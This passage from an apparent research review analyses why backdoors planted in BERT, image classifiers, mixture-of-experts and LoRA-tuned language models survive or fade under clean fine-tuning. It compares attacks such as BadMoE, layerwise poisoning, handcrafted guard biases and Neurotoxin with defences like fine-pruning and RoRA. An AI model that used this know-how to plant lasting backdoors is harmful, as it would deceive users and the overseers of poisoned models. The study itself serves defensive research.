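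Yoo and Kwak also tried poisoning the whole embedding table. This damaged clean accuracy, and the backdoor worked less well than when they changed only the rare rows. They infer that the backdoor had come to rely on the rows of other words, which honest training changed. Of these experiments, this comes closest to directly testing whether rows that get no clean gradient hold a backdoor better than rows that do. The comparison is confounded, though, because poisoning the whole table also kept the model from learning its main task properly.

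The lack of clean gradient can also work against the attacker. If the server takes the median of the clients' changes to each parameter instead of the mean, the honest clients' near-zero changes to the rare word's embedding row keep the median near zero, which removes the attacker's change. The attack recovered noticeably only when the attacker controlled 20% of the clients. Taking medians made training four to five times slower.

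### Does the trigger word have to be rare?

*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compared triggers that differed in how closely they resembled the user's data. The attack trains BERT to produce a fixed output vector whenever the input contains the trigger. The classifier the user later builds on top of BERT assigns some label to that vector, so the trigger produces that label.

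They linked every token to the 500 tokens with the most similar embedding rows, then sorted the vocabulary into four levels by distance from the fine-tuning data. Level 1 tokens occur in the data, and tokens in Levels 2, 3 and 4 are one, two and three links away from a token that does. They drew six random tokens from each level as triggers, then fine-tuned the backdoored model for sentiment, toxicity and spam detection.

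Triggers from level 1 had by far the lowest average attack success rate, below 20% on spam. At higher levels, the average rose and the results varied less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that similarity to the fine-tuning data is one of the main influences on whether a trigger survives.

Level 1 is weak, as one would expect if clean gradients erase backdoors. Missing gradients can't explain the differences among the other three levels, because none of those tokens occurs in the data, so in a BERT classifier all their rows get a gradient of exactly zero. The more likely cause is that the later layers treat similar vectors in similar ways, so training on one word also changes what the model does with that word's neighbours, even if their own rows stay the same.

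Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, got a result that seems to contradict this. They used a similar attack on BERT but planted nine everyday words as triggers at once, then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 Amazon reviews. They measured how many copies of the trigger they had to insert into a review, on average, to change the model's answer, rather than the ASR. A low number means a strong backdoor. In a second test, six of the nine words expressed an opinion and three were neutral.

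| Everyday word | Occurrences | Copies needed | Word in second test | Occurrences | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40,124 | 1.72 | great | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| of | 15,937 | 2.81 | love | 1,303 | 4.75 |
| that | 8,055 | 4.29 | best | 1,215 | 3.20 |
| one | 3,959 | 4.13 | bad | 931 | 14.8 |
| had | 2,040 | 2.52 | waste | 536 | 4.32 |
| way | 1,022 | 2.52 | disappointed | 492 | 2.58 |
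| going | 512 | 2.69 | one | 3,969 | 4.28 |
| already | 256 | 3.16 | can | 2,435 | 2.13 |
| useful | 128 | 3.46 | have | 1,483 | 3.07 |

In the first test, frequent words were no weaker as triggers than infrequent ones, and "the" was the strongest. In the second, "great" and "bad" needed far more copies than any neutral word. Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for sentiment changes how the model treats words that express sentiment but has little effect on how it treats other words.

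Gradients may explain this. "The" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so its gradients should often point in opposite directions and largely cancel. "Great" occurs mostly in positive reviews and should produce a more consistent gradient, which moves parameters much further, especially under Adam. This is a conjecture, because the experiment counted insertions and did not measure gradients.

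The numbers also have weaknesses. Shen and colleagues report them only for the fine-tuned model, so a high number could mean that a backdoor was weak from the start. Each trigger had its own fixed output vector, and in another of their tests the choice of vector affected the result more than the choice of word. "One", which was in both sets, did score almost the same each time. Relevance to the task can't be the whole explanation, since "disappointed" and "best" held up as well as several neutral words. A clean model might also change its answer after eight extra copies of "great", so that backdoor may have been gone entirely.

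The word "the" appeared 40,000 times in the training data, but it rarely activated the backdoor that the model kept. Shen and colleagues had inserted each trigger five times into every poisoned text, and they found that the few copies of "the" in an ordinary sentence did not produce the attacker's output. The actual trigger was an unusually large number of copies, which ordinary reviews rarely contain, so it was largely absent from the training data.

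Shen and colleagues' backdoor was in the later layers, not the embedding table. When they combined a clean model's embedding table with the later layers of a backdoored model, triggered inputs still produced the attacker's output. With the backdoored table and clean later layers, the model behaved like a clean one. Their experiments therefore show how well a backdoor in the later layers survives, whereas Yang and colleagues tested one that was entirely in a single embedding row.

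The trigger's absence from the fine-tuning data thus protects its embedding row, but not the layers that process the row. The backdoor also depends on whether training on the user's task changes how those layers respond to the trigger. Their response to a common word can stay nearly the same if the word is a weak predictor of the label, while their response to an absent word can change if its row resembles those of words in the data.

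This protection also failed when Shen and colleagues used enough fine-tuning data. Most triggers began to weaken beyond 128,000 reviews, and the attack no longer worked at 512,000. Repeating a small dataset for 25 epochs weakened the triggers much less. New reviews may contain the trigger or similar words, and they also give the later layers more to learn, so we can't separate these two effects from this comparison.

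More recent work confirms that a backdoor doesn't need to change the trigger's embedding row. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) planted working backdoors in small language models while keeping the whole embedding table frozen. Backdoors from plain poisoning can also be fragile in newer models. Cui and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning reduced the persistence of these backdoors to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and to less than 5% in LLaMA3.2-1B.

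## Why do backdoors in seldom-activated units survive?

Deeper in a network, a unit that only the trigger activates is the counterpart of a rare word's embedding row. Liu and colleagues argued in *Fine-Pruning*, a 2018 study of image and speech classifiers, that clean fine-tuning leaves such units unchanged. Their argument fits some of their measurements much better than others.

### Pruning the dormant units

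Liu and colleagues reproduced three published attacks. In a face-recognition network trained on 1,283 people, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. A noise pattern made a spoken-digit recogniser label each digit as the next one up. A Post-it note on a traffic sign made a detector mislabel the sign, with no specific wrong label targeted.

In the last convolutional layer of the face and speech networks, they compared each unit's average output on clean and triggered inputs. A "unit" here is a whole channel, which applies the same weights across the input. Some units were active on triggered inputs and nearly inactive on clean ones, as Gu and colleagues had found in *BadNets*.

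A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still look for units that barely activate on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues pruned a layer's units one at a time, starting with the least active, and stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The first units removed were inactive on all inputs. Next came units that only the trigger activated, and the backdoor failed abruptly once 68% to 82% of the layer was gone, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level.

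In fine-pruning, the defender then fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data to recover the lost accuracy. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) under each defence. For traffic signs, the ASR is the fraction of clean accuracy that the trigger removes.

| Task | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
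| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

In the traffic-sign results, fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor and pruning removed most of it, as one would expect if the backdoor sat mostly in dormant units.

The face results don't fit this account. Pruning alone removed the backdoor, so it must have depended on units that clean faces seldom used. But fine-tuning alone also removed it completely, with no loss of clean accuracy. The trigger's pathway continues from those units through the fully connected layers, which get a gradient from clean faces, so fine-tuning may have disrupted the backdoor there. A unit with a low average output may also respond to a few clean faces, which would give its own weights a gradient. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned until the network stopped improving, but they reported neither gradients nor weight changes, so their experiments can't distinguish between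 these explanations.

### Moving the backdoor onto active units

An attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in units that clean inputs already use. Liu and colleagues call this the pruning-aware attack. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its dormant units and trains the rest on poisoned data, then puts the removed units back with their biases lowered so that they stay inactive. A defender who starts by pruning the least active units removes these decoys and leaves the backdoor intact.

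Pruning failed against the attack in all three tasks. In the face network, pruning lowered the ASR only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, pruning until the ASR fell to 13% now reduced clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

Units that respond to clean inputs also get gradients from them, so fine-tuning should remove the pruning-aware backdoor more easily than the ordinary one. This happened in one of three tasks, traffic sign recognition, where fine-tuning alone cut the pruning-aware backdoor's ASR from 89.9% to 41.9% but left the ordinary backdoor's at 92.1%. In speech recognition, the pruning-aware backdoor kept a higher ASR after fine-tuning than the ordinary one, 52% compared with 43.5%. In face recognition, fine-tuning removed both backdoors completely.

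The explanation of fine-pruning also doesn't fully account for the speech results. Against the pruning-aware attack, pruning is supposed to remove only decoys, which are off on every input. Fine-pruning should then do no better than fine-tuning alone, yet it reduced the attack success rate to 0%. Perhaps the pruning continued past the decoys and damaged the network's clean performance, which would have increased the clean loss and therefore the gradients during the fine-tuning that followed.

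Liu and colleagues score each pairing of attack and defence by subtracting the attack success rate from clean accuracy, so a high score favours the defender. They give the scores for speech, and the scores for traffic signs can be calculated the same way.

| Defence | Speech, ordinary attack | Speech, pruning-aware attack | Traffic signs, ordinary attack | Traffic signs, pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
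| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 | −0.064 | 0.453 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 | 0.585 | 0.508 |

Fine-pruning is the defender's better choice in every column, but the attacker's better choice depends on the defence. On traffic signs, the attacker does better to hide the backdoor in dormant units if the defender only fine-tunes, and in active units if the defender prunes first, as expected from the dormancy argument. In speech, both preferences are reversed, although the two fine-pruning scores are nearly equal. Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary attack, which uses dormant units, is the best response to a defender who only fine-tunes, but their speech scores contradict this.

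### Ordinary backdoors can use active units too

The pruning-aware attack takes deliberate effort, but an attacker may get a similar result without trying. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) revisited the sunglasses backdoor studied in *Fine-Pruning*. Veldanda and Garg varied ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, batch size, initial weights and optimiser, and found versions of the backdoor whose units were also active on clean faces. The separation between clean and backdoor units in the 2018 networks therefore came partly from how Liu and colleagues had trained them.

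Veldanda and Garg then tried fine-pruning on nine backdoors in digit, object, traffic-sign and face classifiers. By their count, it brought the ASR below 20% for only one of them. The ASR fell from 99.98% to 95.97% for the sunglasses backdoor, and from 99.8% to 99.7% for a Post-it backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier.

These failures matter for fine-tuning as well as pruning, because fine-pruning ends with training on clean data. If the sunglasses backdoor used units that were active on clean faces, those units' weights received gradients during that training, so dormancy can't explain why the backdoor survived. One plausible alternative is that gradients were small throughout the network, because it already classified 97.9% of clean faces correctly.

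### Writing a backdoor directly into a few units

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) tested dormancy more deliberately in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They edited the weights of working image classifiers by hand instead of training on poisoned data. They picked units that each classifier could do without, strengthened those units' response to the trigger and connected them to the attacker's target class.

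To protect these edits from fine-tuning, Hong and colleagues added what they call a guard bias. They lowered the biases of the chosen units until clean inputs left them mostly at zero, which should block most of the gradient from clean data. They placed the average clean input one to three standard deviations below the point where a unit switches on. If a unit's inputs are normally distributed, some clean examples still activate it and give its weights a gradient, from 16% of them at one standard deviation to 0.1% at three.

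They also argue that earlier layers need no protection, because no gradient passes back through a unit that is off. This holds only for the path through that unit. An earlier unit usually feeds many others, so clean data can still change its weights through the others.

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five epochs on the whole clean test set. Afterwards, the handcrafted backdoors had an attack success rate of 88% to 100%, compared with 82% to 100% for ordinary backdoors from poisoned training. The handcrafted backdoors had a higher rate in nine of twelve comparisons, by up to 6 points, tied in two, and had a lower rate in one.

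The guard bias may have helped, but the ordinary backdoors survived nearly as well without it. The comparison also can't isolate the guard bias's effect, because the handcrafted and poisoned models differed in many other weights. A fairer test would be to fine-tune the same handcrafted model with and without the guard bias.

The handcrafted backdoors also withstood fine-pruning, with an ASR of 81% to 96% when the defence had lowered clean accuracy by 5%. Hong and colleagues had avoided seldom-active channels in the convolutional layers, which the defender prunes, and had put the guarded units in the fully connected layers, which the defender doesn't prune. An attacker can avoid the trade-off in *Fine-Pruning* by using active units in one layer and nearly dormant ones in another. The handcrafted backdoors survived fine-pruning better than poisoned ones by 9 and 27 points in the smaller of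 the two convolutional networks, but did worse by 5 to 17 points in the other.

### Little-used experts in language models

In mixture-of-experts language models, a router sends each token to only a few sub-networks, called experts. A backdoor in one expert might survive fine-tuning on a task that rarely uses that expert, just as a backdoor in a dormant unit does.

In *BADMOE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) based an attack on this idea. They ran 200 clean examples of a task through a model and counted how often the router chose each expert in one layer. They then searched for a two-token trigger that the existing router would send to the least-used experts, usually two. Finally, they kept the router frozen and trained those experts and the attention layers on data in which 1% of the examples contained the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer.

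They attacked three open models: Mixtral-8×7B, OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B. The attack success rate was 97.8% to 100% on two film-review datasets, news classification, forced insults and forced refusals. It was lower on emotion classification, at 61.6% in Mixtral, 76.3% in OLMoE and 92.6% in DeepSeek.

The backdoor depended on the chosen experts. When Wang and colleagues replaced the weights of those experts with clean ones, the trigger worked on none of 200 inputs in any of the three models, down from at least 98%. Replacing the weights of other experts changed nothing. But sending clean inputs through the altered experts never produced the attacker's output, so the experts were only part of the trigger pathway. The attack had also changed the attention layers, which process every token.

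Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored Mixtral on clean instructions using LoRA, a common type of adapter. In this test, the backdoor made the model insult the user. The ASR fell only from 100% to 98.5%, and was still 92.5% after a longer run of three epochs on 4,000 clean examples.

They suggest that the backdoor may survive because little-used experts receive fewer relevant updates, but they did not measure those updates. Their routing counts make this explanation doubtful for Mixtral. The table compares how often clean tokens reached each of the two altered experts with how often they would if the router used all experts equally.

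| Model | Clean tokens reaching each altered expert | Share under equal use |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 19.6% and 22.4% | 25% |
| OLMoE | 1.9% and 0.3% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek | 2.8% and 3.0% | 9.4% |

Wang and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning on Mixtral, where the altered experts were far from dormant: each handled about a fifth of clean tokens, close to an equal share. OLMoE would have been a better test, but even there the less-used of the two altered experts would receive about six tokens from a batch of 2,000. That expert's weights would get a small gradient in most batches, and Adam can turn small gradients into much larger steps.

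Comparing BadMoE with other attacks doesn't settle why its backdoor survives either. After the shorter fine-tuning run, BadMoE kept 98.5% of its original ASR, while three backdoors with ordinary fixed triggers kept between 79% and 92%. Wang and colleagues trained the same experts and attention layers in all four attacks, so BadMoE's advantage must come from its trigger. One untested explanation that fits these results is that a trigger the router doesn't send to the altered experts may leave more of the backdoor in the attention layers, where every clean token can produce a gradient.

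A fifth attack, which edited every expert in one layer, fell from 57.5% to 0.5%. This would be expected if frequent use erased backdoors, but that attack was also much weaker to begin with and changed the weights by a different method.

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in experts with low, medium and high use but compared them only before fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same backdoor would be less likely to survive in a heavily used expert. In Mixtral, backdoors in heavily used experts worked as well as those in little-used ones for news classification, with an ASR of 100% against 99.6%, but less well for forced insults, with 84.5% against 97.8%.

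How often an expert is used also depends on the task. In one OLMoE experiment, Wang and colleagues chose two experts that handled 4% and 10% of tokens in ordinary instructions but 72% and 55% in a dialogue-summarisation dataset. The backdoor worked on 499 of 500 triggered instructions and did not harm the summaries. Fine-tuning this model on dialogues would often send gradients to both experts. Wang and colleagues did not run that fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the backdoor would survive it.

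LoRA complicates the explanation further because attaching adapters only to the attention layers leaves the expert weights unchanged, however many clean tokens reach the experts. Wang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning of all parameters.

Removing little-used experts from every layer, the equivalent of pruning, cut the ASR to 0% in Mixtral and OLMoE. It also lowered the helpfulness score of their answers, on a ten-point scale, from 5.9 to 3.3 for Mixtral and from 5.4 to 2.9 for OLMoE. A language model still needs experts that one task seldom uses, whereas the dormant channels in the 2018 image networks were mostly unneeded. Redirecting tokens away from the least-used experts did less damage but left an ASR of 18% in Mixtral and 0.5% in OLMoE.

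### Experts that respond strongly to the trigger

BadSwitch, the attack in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), selects the experts whose gradients differ most between clean and triggered examples. It records these gradients while training a model on poisoned data. Part of the selection score divides the triggered gradient by the clean one, which favours experts with a small average clean gradient, but an expert doesn't have to be seldom used to be selected. A second round of training then restricts triggered inputs to the selected experts.

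Zhao and colleagues tested Switch Transformer, QwenMoE and DeepSeekMoE, with triggers in half of the training examples. The attack success rate ranged from 90.4% to 100% on sentiment and news classification, and from 52.9% to 100% on two text-generation tasks.

They then fine-tuned part of the backdoored Switch Transformer on clean data. The table shows the effect.

| Task | ASR before | ASR after | Persistence |
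|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 90.4% | 74.6% | 82% |
| News topics | 99.5% | 92.6% | 93% |
| General text generation | 96.4% | 87.5% | 91% |
| Long answers to questions | 80.0% | 68.1% | 85% |

Most of the backdoor survived, but Zhao and colleagues did not fine-tune models backdoored with any of the rival attacks for comparison, so an ordinary backdoor might have lasted just as long.

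It is also unclear how much of BadSwitch is in the weights. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack needs control over routing during inference to keep triggered inputs within the selected experts. When they tested an adapted version on their own three models with normal routing, the ASR never exceeded 15.7%. If a separate rule routes the triggered inputs, clean fine-tuning can't erase it because it isn't a parameter, so the backdoor's survival would be little evidence about gradients.

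Unlike Wang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues measured expert gradients, but only during the poisoned training. They did not track the experts' gradients or weight changes during clean fine-tuning. During the poisoned training, the gradients from triggered examples settled quickly, while those from clean examples kept fluctuating. Clean data therefore still produced gradients in the selected experts, although such gradients can largely cancel out over many steps.

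## What happens to a backdoor in early or frozen layers?

A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning in weights that every clean input uses, unlike the weights of a dormant unit. Fine-tuning often changes early layers less than later ones, though it can still change them enough to break a backdoor. Layers that the user freezes keep the attacker's weights exactly, and a user who trains adapters freezes the entire received model.

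### Poisoning every layer

Kurita and colleagues found that a higher learning rate during fine-tuning weakened their backdoors. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) suspected that this was because the backdoors were mostly in the later layers, which they expected fine-tuning to change the most. They reasoned that ordinary poisoning would put most of a backdoor there because it computes its loss from the last layer's output.

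Their attack on BERT computes the loss at all twelve layers instead. BERT adds a special token to each text and classifies the text from that token's final vector. The attack takes the token's vector after every layer, passes each one through the same output layer, and adds up the results:

training loss = sum over layers of (poisoning loss + clean loss)

The loss is low only if the first layers already push triggered reviews towards the target class.

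Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews for three epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, twice the highest rate they describe as normal for BERT. The table shows the label flip rate (LFR) afterwards. RIPPLe was used without embedding surgery.

| Attacker's data → user's data | No backdoor | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | Layerwise poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
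| IMDB → SST-2 | 8.9% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% |
| IMDB → IMDB | 8.6% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 8.6% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% |

At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, all three attacks survived on SST-2. Plain poisoning and RIPPLe began to fade at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and fell below 50% by 7 × 10⁻⁵. The layerwise backdoor lasted until the rate was almost too high for the model to learn its task.

The weak result in the last row may be due more to the length of the reviews than to forgetting. IMDB reviews average 230 words, compared with 10 for SST-2, and each contained only one trigger. With ten triggers per review, the LFR rose to 55.7% for layerwise poisoning and to 37.0% for plain poisoning, so some of the plain backdoor probably survived too. Li and colleagues don't report the LFR for a clean model with ten triggers.

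Layerwise poisoning wasn't always better than plain poisoning in spam detection. When the attacker and user both had the Lingspam dataset, layerwise poisoning flipped 81.2% of spam messages and plain poisoning flipped 82.1%. When the attacker had Lingspam and the user had Enron e-mails, both flipped about 2%. A variant of layerwise poisoning that responds only to a pair of tokens flipped 91.2% and 32.2% in these two tests. Depth can't explain the difference between the two layerwise versions, since both poison every layer.

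Li and colleagues infer from the model's behaviour that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers. They read a prediction from each layer of the fine-tuned model and found that predictions from the early layers still assigned the target label to reviews containing the trigger, while the backdoor had faded in the top few layers. They also compared the model's internal vectors for a sentence containing the trigger with those for the same sentence containing another rare token instead. The vectors in the early layers differed clearly only after layerwise poisoning.

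This is good evidence that the early layers kept responding to the trigger, but not that their weights moved less. Layerwise poisoning also trains the backdoor into twelve layers at once, so fine-tuning may have more to undo. Planting equally strong backdoors in only the early or only the late layers would separate these explanations.

### How much do early layers move?

Several studies compare a model's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found little change in lower layers and more in higher ones, though even there the new vectors stayed fairly close to the old. In newer language models, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. But each layer works on the output of the one before, so changes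 accumulate, and the last vectors could differ most even if every layer's weights had changed by the same amount.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much fine-tuning changed the attention matrices in each layer of OLMo2-13B, an open language model. The size of the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. They conjecture that the gradient may weaken on its way back from the output.

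Other measurements mostly agree that later layers change more. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found that weight change grows towards the upper layers, although change in the middle layers was most strongly linked to gains in accuracy. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) found more than half of the change in the last third of a 120-billion-parameter model tuned with LoRA. Attention accounted for only 6% of that change, so measuring only the attention matrices can miss most of the change in some architectures.

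The embedding table can be an exception. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports that further training a language model on Tibetan changed the input embeddings and the output layer most. This may be partly because of their size, since a large matrix can have a large total change even if each entry moves little. Still, training on a new language gives many rows a gradient that English text would not.

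A backdoor in an early layer that moves half as far as the last one has only modest protection. Under Adam, a weight moves a distance roughly proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the rate would move the early layers about as far as the last layers moved before. Li and colleagues' learning-rate curve is compatible with an advantage of about that size, although the weight measurements come from a very different model.

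Many individual weights hardly change during fine-tuning, in layers at every depth. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems changed 14.6% of parameters in Qwen3-8B, 27.5% in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 31.5% in Mistral-7B by more than 10⁻⁶. Rounding is one possible cause. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so a gradient update of 0.00002 leaves a weight of that size exactly the same unless the software keeps a more precise copy.

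### What freezing keeps

Users freeze layers to save memory or to preserve abilities the model already has, and Cui and colleagues allow for this in their tests of persistence. If the user freezes the embedding table and the first several layers, those layers turn a triggered input into exactly the same vector before and after fine-tuning. Whether the backdoor still works depends on what the fine-tuned layers do with that vector.

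Suppose the user trains only the output layer. Let *h* be the vector that the frozen layers produce for a clean example, and *v* the vector they produce for a triggered input. With plain gradient descent, one step on the clean example changes a class's logit on the triggered input by

−learning rate × (*p* − *y*) × (*h* · *v*)

leaving aside the layer's bias. As before, *p* − *y* is the gradient at the class's logit on the clean example. If the two vectors have much in common, training on clean examples also changes the answer to triggered inputs, and it can override the backdoor without touching the frozen layers. If they are at right angles, the product *h* · *v* is zero and the step has no effect on the triggered logit. An attacker who sends all triggered inputs to a vector unlike any clean one therefore gains twice from freezing, because the vector stays fixed and the output layer learns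 little about it.

A backdoor can partly survive when only the last layers are retrained. The traffic-sign backdoor in *BadNets*, for example, still did some damage after Gu and colleagues retrained those layers. Still, *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) proposes cleaning image classifiers by training only the last layer.

### Adapters on a poisoned model

LoRA freezes each weight matrix *W* that it adapts and adds the product of two small trained matrices, *B* and *A*:

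new matrix = *W* + *s* × *BA*

The factor *s* scales the addition. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical LoRA with rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The attacker's weights remain in the sum, so *BA* has to cancel or outweigh their effect.

In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same poisoned models. The trigger was a rare token, a fixed sentence or a sentence structure. The user always fine-tuned on clean SST-2 reviews, while the attacker had either IMDB reviews or SST-2 itself. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning.

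| Model and trigger | Full, attacker had IMDB | LoRA, attacker had IMDB | Full, attacker had SST-2 | LoRA, attacker had SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, token | 77.6% | 99.7% | 45.8% | 98.4% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 77.3% | 99.2% |
| BERT, structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| RoBERTa, token | 13.8% | 99.7% | 44.7% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 27.5% | 100% |
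| RoBERTa, structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 79.2% | 97.9% |
| LLaMA, token | 33.7% | 100% | 36.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| LLaMA, structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 92.3% | 98.6% |

The backdoor survived LoRA better in all 18 comparisons, sometimes by more than 80 points. Methods that train even fewer parameters gave similar results. In RoBERTa, a method that trains short sequences of artificial tokens left an average ASR of 90%, and a version with more trainable parameters left 59%.

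Full fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor, though. In LLaMA with the sentence trigger, it cut the ASR to 14.2% when the attacker had trained on IMDB but left it at 99.7% when the attacker had trained on SST-2. All the weights were trainable in both runs. Zhao and colleagues think that fine-tuning overwrites less when the user's data match the attacker's. This would make sense if the poisoned model already classified the user's reviews well, since its gradients would then be small.

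Full fine-tuning also seemed to fail completely on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the ASR stayed above 98% for every model with a token or sentence trigger. These figures are hard to interpret because, if the target label was "ungrammatical", a model that gives this label to a sentence with a nonsense token in the middle may be right. The comparison doesn't include the ASR of a clean model, which would show whether this explains the result.

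### When can the added part win?

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the small rank of *BA* is not the main obstacle. They analyse a simplified model with a single frozen layer and show that the correct label wins on a triggered input if

*s* > (*b* / (*c* − *d*)) × (size of *W* / size of *BA*)

The size of a matrix here is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *b* measures how strongly *W* pushes the triggered input towards the attacker's label, and *c* measures how strongly *BA* pushes the clean input towards the correct label. *d* limits how much the trigger can change *BA*'s push, and *c* must be larger than *d*. The proof requires *b* to be an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, but the paper's assumption makes it a lower limit. The result holds if *b* is the exact strength.

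The threshold is 50 if *W* is twenty times the size of *BA* and we use illustrative values of 0.5 for *b*, 0.3 for *c* and 0.1 for *d*. Luong and Chen's settings for BERT give an *s* of 2. A backdoor can still fail below the threshold, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Luong and Chen measured BERT and RoBERTa and found that *BA* was much smaller than *W* at every layer. One likely reason is that a poisoned model often needs little further training. For example, a BERT model that the attacker had trained on other reviews classified 86% of the user's product reviews correctly before any fine-tuning.

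Luong and Chen tested the idea by increasing *s* after training. In LLaMA, the ASR stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply, but at *s* = 128 the model also lost clean accuracy. Their improved method, RoRA, randomly drops some of the frozen weights during training so that the added matrices have to learn more of the task. It also discourages *BA* from aligning with the main directions of *W*, and enlarges *BA* in the top three layers after training. On SST-2 with the token trigger, RoRA's ASR was 7.5% in BERT, 6.5% in RoBERTa and 2.3% in LLaMA, compared with nearly 100% for ordinary LoRA. These are the best of several runs. Luong and Chen also took the main LoRA and full fine-tuning figures from Zhao and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm the gap between those two methods.

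Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Obliviate*, reached a similar result with backdoors that don't target a particular task. They froze RoBERTa and trained one of three kinds of added module. Two of the attacks they tested send triggered inputs to fixed output vectors, and both kept an ASR above 98% on all three datasets. An attack counted as successful if any of six triggers worked. They then added two terms to the training loss. One enlarges the weights of the added modules, and the other keeps the model from placing too much attention on any single token. Every ASR in these RoBERTa tests fell below 10%, and clean accuracy dropped by an average of 0.8 points.

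The LoRA modules in that experiment made up only 0.47% of the model's parameters, and the training data contained no triggers. So clean training can override a backdoor even when it can't change any weight the attacker set. The defence was weaker against backdoors triggered by sentence structure, which still had an ASR of 31% to 43%. Attackers can also prepare for adapters by simulating the user's adapter training while planting the backdoor in the base model, as in *PETA* (Hong and Wang, 2023).

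### Backdoors that arrive in an adapter

An attacker can also use LoRA to plant the backdoor. If the attacker distributes the adapter as a separate file, the user can inspect or remove it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a backdoor in the base weights may have no such removable part.

In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to make Gemini Nano, a small Google model, answer a particular coding request with code containing a fixed encryption key. With the two largest adapters they tried, the model reproduced a 100-character key perfectly. After fine-tuning on clean data, none of the models produced any part of its key.

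Exact reproduction is a strict measure that a weakened backdoor could fail. Lin and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. In the models that had reproduced the 100-character key perfectly, the perplexity of the malicious answer with that key rose from 1.04 to more than 1,000, so the backdoor was much weaker by this measure too.

This result may differ from those with poisoned base models because the backdoor began in an adapter. If the clean run continued to train that adapter, none of the attacker's changes were frozen. The trigger was also an ordinary request for Python code, much like the requests in the clean data, so clean training probably changed how the model answered it. Lin and colleagues didn't compare this setup with full fine-tuning or with a backdoor in frozen base weights, so we can't tell which difference mattered more.

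## Can an attacker make sure that clean gradients miss the backdoor?

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker guesses which parameters fine-tuning on clean data will barely change. An attacker who can watch the training can measure this instead, which has made backdoors last several times longer in some tests, though they usually still fade. An attacker who can't watch it may try to build the network so that clean inputs give the backdoor exactly zero gradient. This is possible, but mostly in networks that nobody would fine-tune in the ordinary way.

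### Measuring where clean gradients are small

In federated learning, an attacker who takes part as a client can see how the shared model has changed. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses the last round's update to predict the next one. The attacker ranks the parameters by the size of that update, excludes the top few percent, and trains the backdoor into the rest.

The method relies on a few parameters accounting for most of a gradient's length. Suppose the top 5% of parameters account for 90% of the squared length. A typical parameter in the other 95% then gets a gradient about 13 times smaller than a typical one in the top 5%. By keeping the backdoor out of that 5%, the attacker avoids most of the changes that honest clients make to the model. The remaining gradients are small but not zero, so the backdoor should still fade, but more slowly. If the honest clients used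 Adam, which makes the steps of different parameters more similar in size, the attacker would probably gain less.

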